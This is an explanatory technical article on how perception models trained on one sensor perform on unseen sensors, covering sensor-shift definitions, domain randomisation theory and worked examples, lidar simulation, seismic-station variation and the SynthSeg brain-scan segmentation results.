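# How well learned perception works on sensors it was not trained on

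## What changes when the sensor changes

A perception model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that turns sensor readings into a description of the world, such as where the pedestrians are in a camera image, which parts of a brain scan belong to a tumour, or how hard a robot's fingertip presses on a cup. Engineers build one by collecting many readings, labelling them with the right answers and adjusting the network until its outputs match the labels. The readings come from particular devices, but the finished model often runs on others, because a hospital replaces its scanner or a carmaker installs the same software in a smaller car. Its accuracy can then fall even if the patients or streets are much the same.

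### The sensor as a function

A sensor can be written as a function that turns a scene s into a reading x:

x = h(s; φ) + noise

Here φ stands for the sensor parameters, the numbers that describe how the device turns a scene into data. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for driver-assistance systems and gives exposure, ISO (a camera's sensitivity setting), shutter speed and radar range as examples of φ. The noise level usually depends on the device too, so it also belongs in φ, and treating noise as something added on is a convenience.

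Gamage and Donzella (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception*, write nearly the same function and extend it to a detector's output. If a fixed detector D processes the reading, its output is D(h(s; φ)), so the list of detected vehicles depends on φ as well as on the scene. Changing φ can therefore change the list even when the street and the software stay the same.

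In the simplest model of a camera, an object of height H at distance Z covers fH/Z pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away covers 50 pixels if f is 1,000 and 100 pixels if f is 2,000. A network that learned to judge distance only from the camera with the shorter focal length will tend to put the car at 15 metres when given an image from the other. *UniDrive*, a framework for driving models that have to work with many camera arrangements, identifies this step from a flat image to a three-dimensional world as the source of the models' sensitivity to camera changes.

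A lidar is a laser scanner that measures distance from reflected light, and its φ includes the angles of its beams. Beams 0.4 degrees apart are about 21 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so roughly eight cross a standing adult at that distance. At 1.3 degrees the gap is about 68 centimetres, and two or three beams cross the same adult. Two magnetic resonance scanners may differ in slice thickness. A lesion 3 millimetres across spans three or four slices that are 1 millimetre thick. If the slices are 5 millimetres thick, it falls within one or two, and each averages it with the healthy tissue around it.

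In the camera example, a model given f could correct 15 metres to 30, because the information is still in the image. In the other two examples, the sparser lidar and the thicker slices never recorded the missing detail, so a model can only guess it from experience, whatever the training method.

The make-up of the training data explains much of why networks fail even where the information survives. Gamage and Donzella note that sensor parameters stay fixed throughout the recording of a typical driving dataset. The network is therefore trained on only one value of φ, and nothing in training discourages it from relying on that value. *Towards Sensor Data Abstraction of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Reichert, Lang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that had to work out the relative position of two patches cut from one photograph. It seems to have used chromatic aberration, the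 colour fringing that a lens produces, rather than the content of the picture. Reichert and colleagues thought that large collections of ordinary photographs could avoid such bias because they came from many different consumer cameras, but that driving datasets in 2021 lacked this variety.

### The scores

Four scores are common in research on this problem. Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Dice overlap is 2|A∩B| / (|A|+|B|), where A is the region a model marks and B is the correct region. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) is the average of |A∩B| / |A∪B| over all classes of object. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

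Scores on different metrics are not interchangeable. An intersection-over-union (IoU) of 0.67 for a single region corresponds to a Dice overlap of 0.80. Mean IoU (mIoU) also depends heavily on the list of classes. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) merged the 19 classes of a driving dataset into seven, which raised one network's mIoU from 64.3% to 87.3%. If a new scanner raises all of a model's scores by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUC do not change, but a hospital that uses a fixed cut-off will start classifying too many people as ill.

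### Three kinds of sensor variation

Carmakers sell many platforms, trim levels and regional versions, and over a model's lifetime they update sensors, move them or leave them out. *Toward a universal perception layer* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covers driver-assistance systems that do not depend on particular sensors. It sorts the resulting differences into sensor-instance, sensor-suite and sensor-state variation, a scheme that also works well for sensors outside cars.

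Instance variation is a difference between individual sensors. The sensors may be products with different specifications or two units from the same production line, since Reichert and colleagues count resolution, field of view and manufacturing tolerances among the features that shape the data.

Suite variation is a difference in the number or placement of sensors, and it can occur even when the individual devices are identical. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) simulates a sport utility vehicle and a subcompact with the same six cameras, which are mounted 50 centimetres lower and closer together on the subcompact. According to *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition on robust robot perception, most existing work assumes one fixed configuration, although layouts vary across vehicles and fleets.

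State variation happens within one device, through its settings, wear or faults. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed printed pictures with one camera on a tripod, under five light levels and 27 combinations of ISO, aperture and shutter speed. In one of their set-ups, image classifiers averaged 86.7% accuracy with the best single combination, chosen in hindsight, and 56.4% over all 27. The gap is large, although the sample was only 20 pictures.

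The borders between these kinds are soft. A knock that tilts a camera is a fault and also a change of placement.

### Telling the sensor from the scene

Sensor shift is a difference between training and use that comes from the sensor, its settings or its mounting, rather than from the scene. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, lists scene changes in layout, object size, crowding and background, and notes that one city may have more pedestrians than another. In medicine, the equivalent of a scene change is a new group of patients.

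The two usually arrive together, for mundane reasons. A research team records a dataset with its own car in its own city, and a hospital uses its own scanner on the people who live nearby. To see what this does to the evidence, write R(φ, P) for a model's average error with sensor parameters φ on scenes drawn from a population P. Moving from (φ₀, P₀) to (φ₁, P₁) changes the error by

R(φ₁, P₁) − R(φ₀, P₀) = [R(φ₁, P₀) − R(φ₀, P₀)] + [R(φ₁, P₁) − R(φ₁, P₀)]

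The bracket that holds P₀ fixed measures the performance lost to the sensor change, and the other measures the performance lost to the new scenes. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives only the total. Separating the two losses requires R(φ₁, P₀), the new sensor's result on the old scenes, and therefore paired capture, in which several sensors record the same scene. Embacher and colleagues note that earlier cross-dataset studies "inevitably include both" gaps. They found no public dataset in which two complete sets of cameras filmed the same streets from different heights, so they used a simulator.

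Abou Haidar and colleagues come close to isolating the sensor's effect with real lidar. They trained networks on two datasets, nuScenes and SemanticKITTI, and tested them without adjustment on a third, ParisLuco3D. nuScenes and ParisLuco3D use the same scanner model, a 32-beam Velodyne, while SemanticKITTI uses a 64-beam one.

| Network | nuScenes, at home | nuScenes to ParisLuco3D (same scanner model) | SemanticKITTI, at home | SemanticKITTI to ParisLuco3D (different scanner) |
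|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 73.5 | 32.5 | 64.3 | 33.3 |
| CENet | 73.3 | 31.6 | 62.6 | 2.9 |

*Scores are mIoU in per cent.*

Minkowski, which divides space into small cubes, lost more than half its score with no change of scanner model, so new streets and weather alone can greatly reduce performance. CENet, which flattens each scan into an image, collapsed only when the scanner changed too. Abou Haidar and colleagues conclude that most methods transfer better from nuScenes, largely because the sensor matches. Their scores only partly support this, because three of the seven networks did better from SemanticKITTI, including Minkowski by a very small margin. The two training sets also use different class lists, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the sensor.

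*Causality matters in medical imaging*, by Castro and colleagues, uses "acquisition shift" for the effect of different scanners or imaging protocols. It distinguishes this from annotation shift, where sites label the same image differently, and manifestation shift, where the disease itself appears differently in the body. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* also lists population shift, a change of cohort. Moving a model between hospitals can cause several of these shifts at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset called iCAD. A program that called every mass malignant would be 26% accurate at Emory and over 99% accurate on iCAD because of the difference in case mix alone.

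Holding the scene fixed helps isolate the sensor's effect, but it has to be done carefully. *FIND* (2026), a study of lidar object detection, applied artificial corruptions to identical driving scenes and found the same kind of narrow-band disturbance in the data as between two real datasets. This is fair evidence that differences in street content did not cause the disturbance. But the corruptions included changes to the scene (fog and rain) as well as to the sensor (lost beams and crosstalk). Yuan and colleagues found that print size was another confounder. With the same camera, pictures and lights, printing the pictures larger raised accuracy under automatic exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%.

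The sensor may still play a large part. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) measured how easily a simple classifier can tell two sets of phone motion data apart, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. Moving the phone to another place on the body gave a score of 0.912. Changing the people, devices and recording protocol together, with the phone in roughly the same position, gave 0.781. However, these scores measure differences in the data, and a high score need not mean an equally large loss of accuracy.

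### What counts as unseen

An unseen sensor is one whose data, labelled or unlabelled, was not used to train or choose the model. A team that trains ten networks and keeps the one that does best on a new scanner has used that scanner's data, even if none of the networks trained on it.

The source domain is the setting the training data comes from, and the target domain is the setting where the model is used. Domain adaptation adjusts a model with data from the target domain, usually unlabelled. Domain generalisation trains a model to perform well on target domains from which no data is available. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (2026) both distinguish the two by whether the method has access to target data. By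 that rule, test-time adaptation, which *FIND* uses, is a form of domain adaptation, because the model changes in response to the target's readings while it runs.

Zero-shot transfer means running a model on a new sensor without retraining it on that sensor's data, however the model was originally trained. Some systems still need a few calibration readings, which are measurements of known references that show how the particular device responds. Researchers who claim zero-shot transfer should report any calibration readings they used.

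The definition of "unseen" is hard to apply when a perception model trained on one unit of a scanner runs on another unit of the same product. The new unit is literally unseen because it supplied no training data, but that is a weak claim if the units hardly differ. Abou Haidar and colleagues treat two units of the same scanner model as having no sensor shift. This is reasonable for a first comparison, but it ignores manufacturing tolerances and differences in mounting, and it depends on correct records of which scanner was used. Abou Haidar and colleagues list the nuScenes scanner as a Velodyne HDL-32E, for example, while Rist and colleagues list it as a VLP-32. It is safest to report such a test as one on a new unit of a seen scanner model.

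The experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that changing only a camera's exposure settings can greatly reduce accuracy, even when the training data included images from that camera. It makes sense to call this sensor shift on a seen sensor and to state the settings.

The hardest case to classify is a new sensor whose specification went into the simulator that produced the training data. It meets the definition of an unseen sensor, because no reading from the device entered training. But the developers knew φ, or much of it, which is impossible for someone whose customers will install sensors that do not exist yet. Rist and colleagues count a model of the target sensor as prior knowledge, alongside target scans and labels, and train without any of them. They describe earlier lidar work that imitated the target's scans from its specifications, and so needed accurate specifications instead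 of target data. It seems right to call such a sensor unseen and to add that its specification was known. Domain randomisation, which draws simulated sensor parameters from wide ranges, depends less on any one specification, but people still choose the ranges, and they may do so with the target's data sheet in mind.

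## Training on randomised sensor parameters

Training a network on only one value of φ doesn't prepare it for others, so an obvious remedy is to train it on many. Driving hundreds of different cameras down the same streets would cost too much. Domain randomisation uses a simulator instead, which can change the camera between images with almost no extra work.

### Origin

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea of randomising simulators to 1997, when Jakobi, who worked on evolved robot controllers, proposed that a simulator should completely vary whatever has no basis in reality and slightly vary the rest. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks that process camera images. They hypothesised that with enough variety in the simulator, the network would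 treat a real photograph as one more variation.

Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate a particular object on a table from a single webcam image. The training images were crude renderings with surfaces in random colours, gradients and checks, and each had new clutter, textures, lighting, image noise and a new camera position. The team first placed the simulated camera by hand, roughly where the real one stood. For each rendering, they then moved it within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, turned it by up to 0.1 radians and scaled its field of view by up to 5%.

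On 480 real images the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated ones. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Most of the benefit seems to have come from varying the scene. Without clutter in training, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, and accuracy dropped markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without camera randomisation, the error for an object alone on the table rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, while omitting image noise made almost no difference.

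The experiment is weaker evidence about new sensors than its fame suggests. It used one webcam that never moved, and the simulator started from the webcam's approximate position and field of view. Tobin and colleagues also tried six combinations of training settings in each experiment and reported the best network. If they picked it by its error on the real images, the webcam was not strictly unseen.

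### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training makes R(φ, P), the average error from the previous section, small at the one φ behind the dataset. Domain randomisation picks a distribution p(φ) over sensors and makes the average of R over that distribution small:

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( D(h(s; φ) + noise; θ), y ) ], with s drawn from P and φ drawn from p(φ)

Here D is the network, θ its adjustable weights, y the right answer and ℓ the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake.

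In each training step, the simulator generates a new scene, such as a table with a cone on it, and samples a new φ. Because the simulator placed the cone, y is known exactly. The simulator computes the reading that a sensor with parameters φ would give of the scene and passes it to the network, usually without φ. The network outputs an estimate of y. The training program then computes the loss and how it would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In practice, each step averages over a batch, and Tobin and colleagues used batches of 25 to 100 images.

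*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes a loss that encourages a network to ignore an image property if the right answer does not depend on it. Such a loss causes trouble when a sensor destroys information. For example, when thick slices have averaged a 3-millimetre lesion almost away, the label still marks it, and the loss rewards the network for guessing where lesions usually are.

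Data augmentation, which alters existing training images, looks similar to domain randomisation but can do less. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes the two by whether they can change the step that turns the state of the world into an image. Domain randomisation can change this step, but augmentation can only change the resulting image. For example, augmentation can brighten a photograph, but moving the camera sideways requires the simulator because the new view may show surfaces that were hidden in the old one.

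### A sensor with an unknown gain

This example shows how averaging over sensors affects a model. Let s be the sideways force on a robot's fingertip, normalised to mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor outputs x = g·s, where the gain g varies between sensors, and the model estimates the force as a·x. Its average squared error on a sensor with gain g is (ag − 1)².

Suppose a sensor multiplies the true signal by a gain g, and a model estimates the signal by multiplying the sensor's reading by a learned factor a. A model trained only at g = 1 learns a = 1. If g varies independently of the signal during training, the average squared error is proportional to a²E[g²] − 2aE[g] + 1, which is smallest at a = E[g]/E[g²]. For g uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, E[g] is 1 and E[g²] is 13/12, so the model learns a = 12/13.

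| Gains in training | a | Error at g = 0.5 | Error at g = 1 | Error at g = 1.5 | Average, g from 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.923 | 0.290 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.077 |

This is a poor return. The high-gain sensor improves a lot, the other two get worse, and the average barely moves. The trouble is that one reading says very little about the gain, and no single a suits every sensor. (A more flexible model would do slightly better, because a very large reading hints at a high gain.)

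For squared error there is an exact expression for the best possible answer to a reading x:

E[y | x] = ∫ E[y | x, φ] p(φ | x) dφ

The ideal model computes the best answer for each possible sensor and averages these answers, weighting each by how likely that sensor is given the reading. This leads to three different outcomes, depending on what the reading contains.

If the reading gives little information about φ, the weights stay spread across the possible values of φ, and the model predicts a compromise between the answers for those values, as it does above. Similarly, a network trained on both cameras from the previous section, with no information about the focal length, would place a car somewhere between the two possible distances.

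If the input does reveal φ, all the weight falls on one sensor and the model can correct for it. Suppose the robot presses on a reference with a known force of 2 and the sensor reads 3. Then g is 1.5, and dividing every later reading by 1.5 gives the true force exactly. Some touch-sensor models take calibration images as an extra input for this reason. A model could also estimate g without a reference, from many readings of the same sensor, because the average of x² approaches g² when s has variance 1. But this estimate depends on the scenes. If the robot moves to a job with forces twice as large, the model's estimate of g will double and its force estimates will be half the true values.

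The model may also learn features that do not depend on the sensor parameters φ. For example, the ratio of two readings, x₁/x₂, equals s₁/s₂ whatever the gain. It gives the relative force of two presses, which may be all the task needs, but not the absolute force of either.

The training objective does not specify which of these a network should learn, and a low average loss is not enough to tell which one it has learned. Errors that change steadily with φ are a sign of hedging.

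### Modelling one sensor closely

The opposite of randomising sensor parameters is to measure a particular device and build a simulator that behaves like it. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a commercial lidar that detects single photons. The VisionSIM simulator renders a clean scene, then applies a physical model of the sensor, so one rendering can be reused for many sensors.

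For each pixel, this lidar counts photons by arrival time. The model for the expected rate of arrivals is

λ(t) = (T ∗ r)(t) + background light

where T is what the scene would send back from an infinitely short pulse, r is the device's impulse response (the shape into which it smears such a pulse), and ∗ means that every echo in T takes on the shape r. The simulator draws random photon arrivals at this rate and then discards some of them, because the real detector goes blind for about 11 nanoseconds after each detection. Light travels 1.65 metres out and back in that time. A very bright object therefore fills the early part of the record and hides later photons, and it appears closer than it is.

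To find the impulse response, r, Jungerman and colleagues pointed the lidar at a black tarpaulin and simulated the same view, starting with a single spike for r. They compared the simulated and measured records and used gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to adjust the curve over 1,000 rounds. They measured glare separately by shining an infrared torch into the receiver and recording how the light spread for 49 positions. The test scene contained a reflective stop sign, which causes both glare and lost photons. Modelling glare, lost photons and the fitted response lowered the root-mean-square error of the simulated depth (an average that gives large errors extra weight) by about 1.53 metres.

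The simulated readings match the real ones much more closely, but this result comes from one device and a few scenes, and it does not yet show that a perception model trained on them would work better. Jungerman and colleagues also compared simulated and real readings for four other kinds of sensor. For an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of full images, the counts of brightening and darkening events were off by 1.5% and 5.8%. For a depth camera that measures the phase of modulated light, the mean error was 0.13 radians. They convert this to 5.3 centimetres of depth, though their own formula for the camera's range gives about 7.8 centimetres.

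VisionSIM fits its simulator to one sensor. In the gain example, this would mean measuring g for that sensor, so p(φ) would narrow to almost a single value. The fit should help most on that device and much less on a different lidar. It also requires real data captured with the device, so a network trained on the fitted simulator has used the sensor's data indirectly, and the sensor no longer counts as unseen under the definition in the previous section.

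### What theory guarantees

Most of the theory of domain randomisation is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. There, φ usually describes how the world responds to actions, for example through friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the program observes the state of the world directly, with no imperfect sensor in between. Its results therefore apply to perception only by analogy, although one part of the argument carries over well.

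Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set of M environments, one of which is the real one, though nobody knows which. Training finds the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average reward over the whole set. The gap is the reward this policy loses in the real environment compared with the best policy for that environment. Over H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the worst possible gap is H. Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most of the order of

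D √(M³ H log(MH))

provided that the program can get from any state to any other in D steps on average. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as H grows. If every two environments also differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only like a power of log H. They prove a limit in the other direction too: for any policy, there is some set of environments in which the gap is at least of the order of √(DMH).

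The guarantee depends on memory. A policy that remembers what has happened can work out which environment it is in and act accordingly. Chen and colleagues note that without memory, a policy's loss per step cannot vanish in the worst case. The theory therefore supports randomisation mainly where the model can infer φ. It gives much less support where the model sees one image at a time and has to compromise between possible values of φ.

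Real parameters are usually continuous, and no random draw will hit the real value exactly. Chen and colleagues then need the probability ν that a draw lands within a distance ε of the real environment, and their bound divides by ν. The reason is simple enough to restate for perception. Call a model's excess loss on a sensor the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest loss achievable with that sensor. Suppose some model keeps its excess loss below C on every sensor. The trained model has the lowest average loss, so its average excess loss is also below C. Since excess loss is never negative, its average over the share ν of draws near the real sensor can be at most C/ν. If it also changes by no more than L per unit of distance in φ, the excess loss on the real sensor is at most

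C/ν + Lε

This assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real sensor for some φ, that the distribution puts enough probability near that φ, and that training finds the model that performs best on average. C is small only if a single model can do well on all the sensors. In the gain example, no model can do this without a reference reading.

The number ν also falls quickly as parameters are added. If there are six and each must fall within a particular tenth of its range, ν is one in a million and the bound is useless. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) objects to uniform ranges because the chance of drawing a model close to reality is exponentially small in many dimensions, so the designer needs strong prior knowledge to choose p(φ). The model may still work, since networks often do well between the values they were trained on, but this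 bound can't guarantee it.

A model can instead be trained to minimise its error on the worst sensor in the range, rather than its average error. For gains between 0.5 and 1.5, this gives a = 1 and a worst error of 0.25. Minimising the average error gives a worst error of 0.290, so the randomised model's worst error is higher than that of a model trained only on g = 1. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for safe transfer from simulation to real robots, addresses a similar problem, since meeting a safety limit on average over simulated environments does not guarantee meeting it in the real one. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomisation with robust control, which designs for the worst case in a set of possible systems, on a standard control problem with linear dynamics. With a well-chosen distribution, domain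 randomisation approaches the best possible controller at the optimal rate as data from the system accumulate. When data are few, robust control does better.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) replace hand-picked ranges with a distribution fitted to recordings from the real system. They prove that the fit converges to the true parameters as recordings accumulate. Their main assumptions are that some setting of the simulator matches the real system and that no other setting, or mixture of settings, explains the data equally well. In the limit, the distribution narrows to a single point, and the method becomes ordinary measurement of the system. The result is useful for a sensor that is available to measure, but it gives no guarantee for an unseen one.

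### Choosing the ranges

Wider ranges are more likely to include the real sensor, but they also force the model to compromise between more possible sensors. If g runs from 0 to 2 in training, the model learns a = 0.75. Its average error on sensors with g between 0.5 and 1.5 is then 0.109, which is worse than the 0.083 it would have without randomisation.

Experiments on robot movement show the same trade-off. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow randomisation ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ones and 0.265 with wide ones. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), narrow randomisation often beat none when the test conditions were centred on the simulator's standard settings,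 and further widening could reduce the gain. Neither experiment varied the input to a perception model, so the test of narrower ranges in SynthSeg, a brain-scan model, is more relevant.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the system as well as is practical and then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. If a measurement narrows the gain to between 0.9 and 1.1, the average error within that range falls to 0.003. It also advises preserving the dependencies between parameters. For instance, a higher ISO setting on a camera normally comes with more visible noise, so sampling the two independently uses training time on cameras that do not exist. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if sampling almost never produces values near it. It also describes automatic domain randomisation,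 which starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the model performs well enough within it.

For an unseen sensor, developers can measure several existing devices and base the randomisation ranges on the spread between them. This seems better grounded than choosing ranges that look wide enough, but it assumes that the new sensor will resemble the existing ones.

Randomising a simulator's parameters, over any range, does not help with an effect that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a real touch sensor has a gain of 1 but adds a constant 0.2 to every reading, and the simulator varied only the gain. A reference force of 1 now reads 1.2, so a model that uses the reference infers a gain of 1.2 and divides by it. Its squared error is 0.056, whereas a model that assumed a gain of 1 would have an error of 0.040. Calibration increases the error here because the simulator left out the constant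 offset. Even detailed simulators leave out some effects. VisionSIM does not yet model crosstalk between neighbouring lidar detectors, and its design prevents it from directly simulating effects such as light scattered by fog.

### Earthquakes recorded by changing sets of stations

Jia, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sensoformer*, tested which kinds of randomisation matter when the physics is messy. Their network estimates an earthquake's magnitude, the orientation of its fault and the direction of slip from the seismic stations that happened to record it. Both the number and the positions of the stations change from one event to the next, so this is a case of suite variation. Jia and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 simulated earthquakes, with four randomisation modules:

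- Earth structure: each event uses one of 17 profiles of how fast seismic waves travel at different depths under southern California.
- Waveform distortion: the arrival time of the first waves shifts by up to 8% either way, the two main wave types grow or shrink independently (by factors of 0.5 to 2 and 0.5 to 3), and a decaying tail imitates scattered waves.
- Noise: each signal gets one of more than 50,000 real background recordings, scaled to at most 0.3 of the signal's peak.
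- Station dropout: for events with more than 50 stations, a random 30 to 50 remain.

Only station dropout and part of the noise belong to φ as this reference uses the term. Earth structure and scattering lie between the earthquake and the sensor, so they count as part of the scene.

Jia and colleagues measured error as the Kagan angle, the smallest rotation that aligns the predicted fault mechanism with the one in a catalogue of real earthquakes. They then removed one module at a time.

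| Version | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| All four modules | 23.9° | 19.7° |
| White noise instead of recorded noise | 29.7° | 22.1° |
| No waveform distortion | 28.3° | 21.3° |
| No station dropout | 27.7° | 20.4° |
| No variation in Earth structure | 27.4° | 20.0° |

Removing any of the randomisation modules raised the mean error by 3.5 to 5.8 degrees, but the median by only 0.3 to 2.4. Randomisation therefore seems to have prevented some very bad answers more than it improved typical ones. Realistic noise mattered most, whereas noise hardly mattered in Tobin and colleagues' experiment. The difference is plausible because a seismic signal from a distant station can be faint, while a cone on a lit table is easy to see. The network's design mattered more than any of the modules, because processing the two wave types together instead of separately raised the mean error to 36.0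 degrees.

After the simulated training, Jia and colleagues trained the model further on about 1,700 real earthquakes from southern California and tested it on others from the same region, so these results are not zero-shot. The background noise also came from recordings made there. The test therefore covers new earthquakes and new combinations of stations, but the model had already been trained on data from the same network of instruments.

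The mean error was 6.6 degrees on simulated earthquakes and 23.9 degrees on real ones. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to complicated rock structures that the simulator lacks. But they also say the median error on real events is about as large as the disagreement between catalogues made by human analysts. If so, a good part of the difference may come from errors in the labels, which better simulation would not remove.

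## Brain scans: a model trained only on synthetic images

Sensor shift is hard to handle in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), because two scans of the same brain can look almost like negatives of each other. The scanner excites hydrogen nuclei with radio pulses and records the signal they give off as they relax. Tissues relax at different speeds, and the operator picks pulse timings to bring out particular differences. In a T1-weighted scan, white matter is brighter than grey matter and the fluid around the brain is dark. A T2-weighted scan reverses this order, and a FLAIR scan looks like a T2-weighted one with the fluid made dark. Slice thickness also varies. Research teams usually record voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 1 millimetre wide in every direction, whereas hospital doctors often prefer fewer, thicker slices because they can inspect them faster.

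A segmentation program labels each voxel with the structure it belongs to. Researchers use the labels to measure, for example, how far the hippocampus has shrunk in Alzheimer's disease. A network trained only on T1-weighted scans learns that white matter is bright, which causes errors on T2-weighted scans. In *SynthSeg*, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021) trained one network to segment scans of different types, using only synthetic images. The full journal version followed in 2023.

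### Making a scan from a label map

The synthetic scans are made from label maps, which are three-dimensional charts that give the structure at each voxel but contain no brightness values. Billot and colleagues used 1,020 of these maps. Experts drew 20 by hand, and software produced the rest from scans of young adults and of older people, some of them with Alzheimer's disease. At each training step, the program picks one map and turns it into a new synthetic scan.

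It first rotates the map by up to 20 degrees about each axis, shifts it by up to 30 millimetres, stretches it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, shears it slightly and bends it with a smooth random deformation. These changes imitate different head positions and differences between people, so they are mostly changes to the scene.

Contrast comes next. For every structure k, the program draws a mean brightness μₖ and a spread σₖ. It then draws the brightness G of each voxel v from a normal distribution:

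μₖ ~ U(0, 255), σₖ ~ U(0, 35)

G(v) ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²), where k is the structure at v

U(a, b) means every value between a and b is equally likely. The means represent the pulse sequence and its timings, which determine how bright each tissue looks. The spreads represent unevenness within a tissue and the scanner's thermal noise.

Real scans are also brighter in some regions than in others, largely because the radio coils do not cover the head evenly. To imitate this "bias field", the program draws a 4 × 4 × 4 grid of random numbers with a standard deviation of up to 0.6, enlarges it smoothly into a field B and multiplies:

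G_B(v) = G(v) · exp(B(v))

It then rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1 and raises it to a random power:

I(v) = [(G_B(v) − min G_B) / (max G_B − min G_B)]^exp(γ), γ ~ N(0, 0.4)

The gamma change lightens or darkens the middle tones, and about two-thirds of its exponents fall between 0.53 and 1.88. It covers some of the ways protocols and image-processing software distribute brightness, though it doesn't correspond to any single part of a scanner.

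The last step imitates thick slices. The program picks a slice direction, a spacing and a thickness, all in millimetres, and computes the width of a blur:

r_spac ~ U(1, 9), r_thick ~ U(1, r_spac)

σ_blur = 0.73 · α · r_thick, α ~ U(0.95, 1.05)

The program blurs the scan by this amount, samples it at the chosen spacing and interpolates back to 1-millimetre voxels. Spacing and thickness are protocol settings, and α allows for scanners whose slices differ a little from their nominal thickness. Half the time, the program also leaves out the skull, because many research datasets remove it. It adds white matter lesions with the same probability.

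For each synthetic scan, the network is trained to predict the deformed label map, which stays at 1 millimetre resolution even when the scan has thick slices. The network therefore has to fill in the missing detail from typical anatomy. This is useful for the hippocampus, which has a similar shape in most people, but riskier for anything unusual.

The network is a U-Net, the most common design for medical images. Training took 300,000 steps of one scan each, or about seven days on one graphics processor. The network segments a new scan in about ten seconds.

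Billot and colleagues trained the model without real scans, but they used T1, T2 and deep-brain-stimulation (DBS) scans from seven people to tune the random ranges and choose the final weights. The scanners that produced those scans were therefore not strictly unseen by the definition in the first section. They used no CT or proton-density scans for training or selection.

### The scores in 2023

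Billot and colleagues used about 5,000 scans from five kinds of MRI and from computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays. They compared SynthSeg with the same U-Net trained on real T1 scans, with SIFA, a domain adaptation method that needs retraining for each target, and with SAMSEG. SAMSEG needs no training. It fits the brightness of each tissue to each new scan, which takes about 15 minutes.

| Test scans | People | SynthSeg | T1 network | SIFA | SAMSEG |
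|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same dataset as the T1 network's training | 15 | 0.88 | 0.91 | – | 0.85 |
| T1, ADNI | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| T1, seven mixed datasets | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| T2 | 15 | 0.86 | – | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DBS | 15 | 0.86 | – | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Proton density | 8 | 0.84 | – | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | 2,393 | 0.78 | – | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| CT, 3 mm slices | 6 | 0.76 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

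*Scores are mean Dice overlap. ADNI is a large Alzheimer's disease study with many scanners and protocols.*

SynthSeg scored three Dice points (0.03) lower than the T1 network on T1 scans, the type that network was trained on, but it can segment scans on which the T1 network fails completely. It also scored higher than SIFA on every target, although SIFA was trained with scans from each one.

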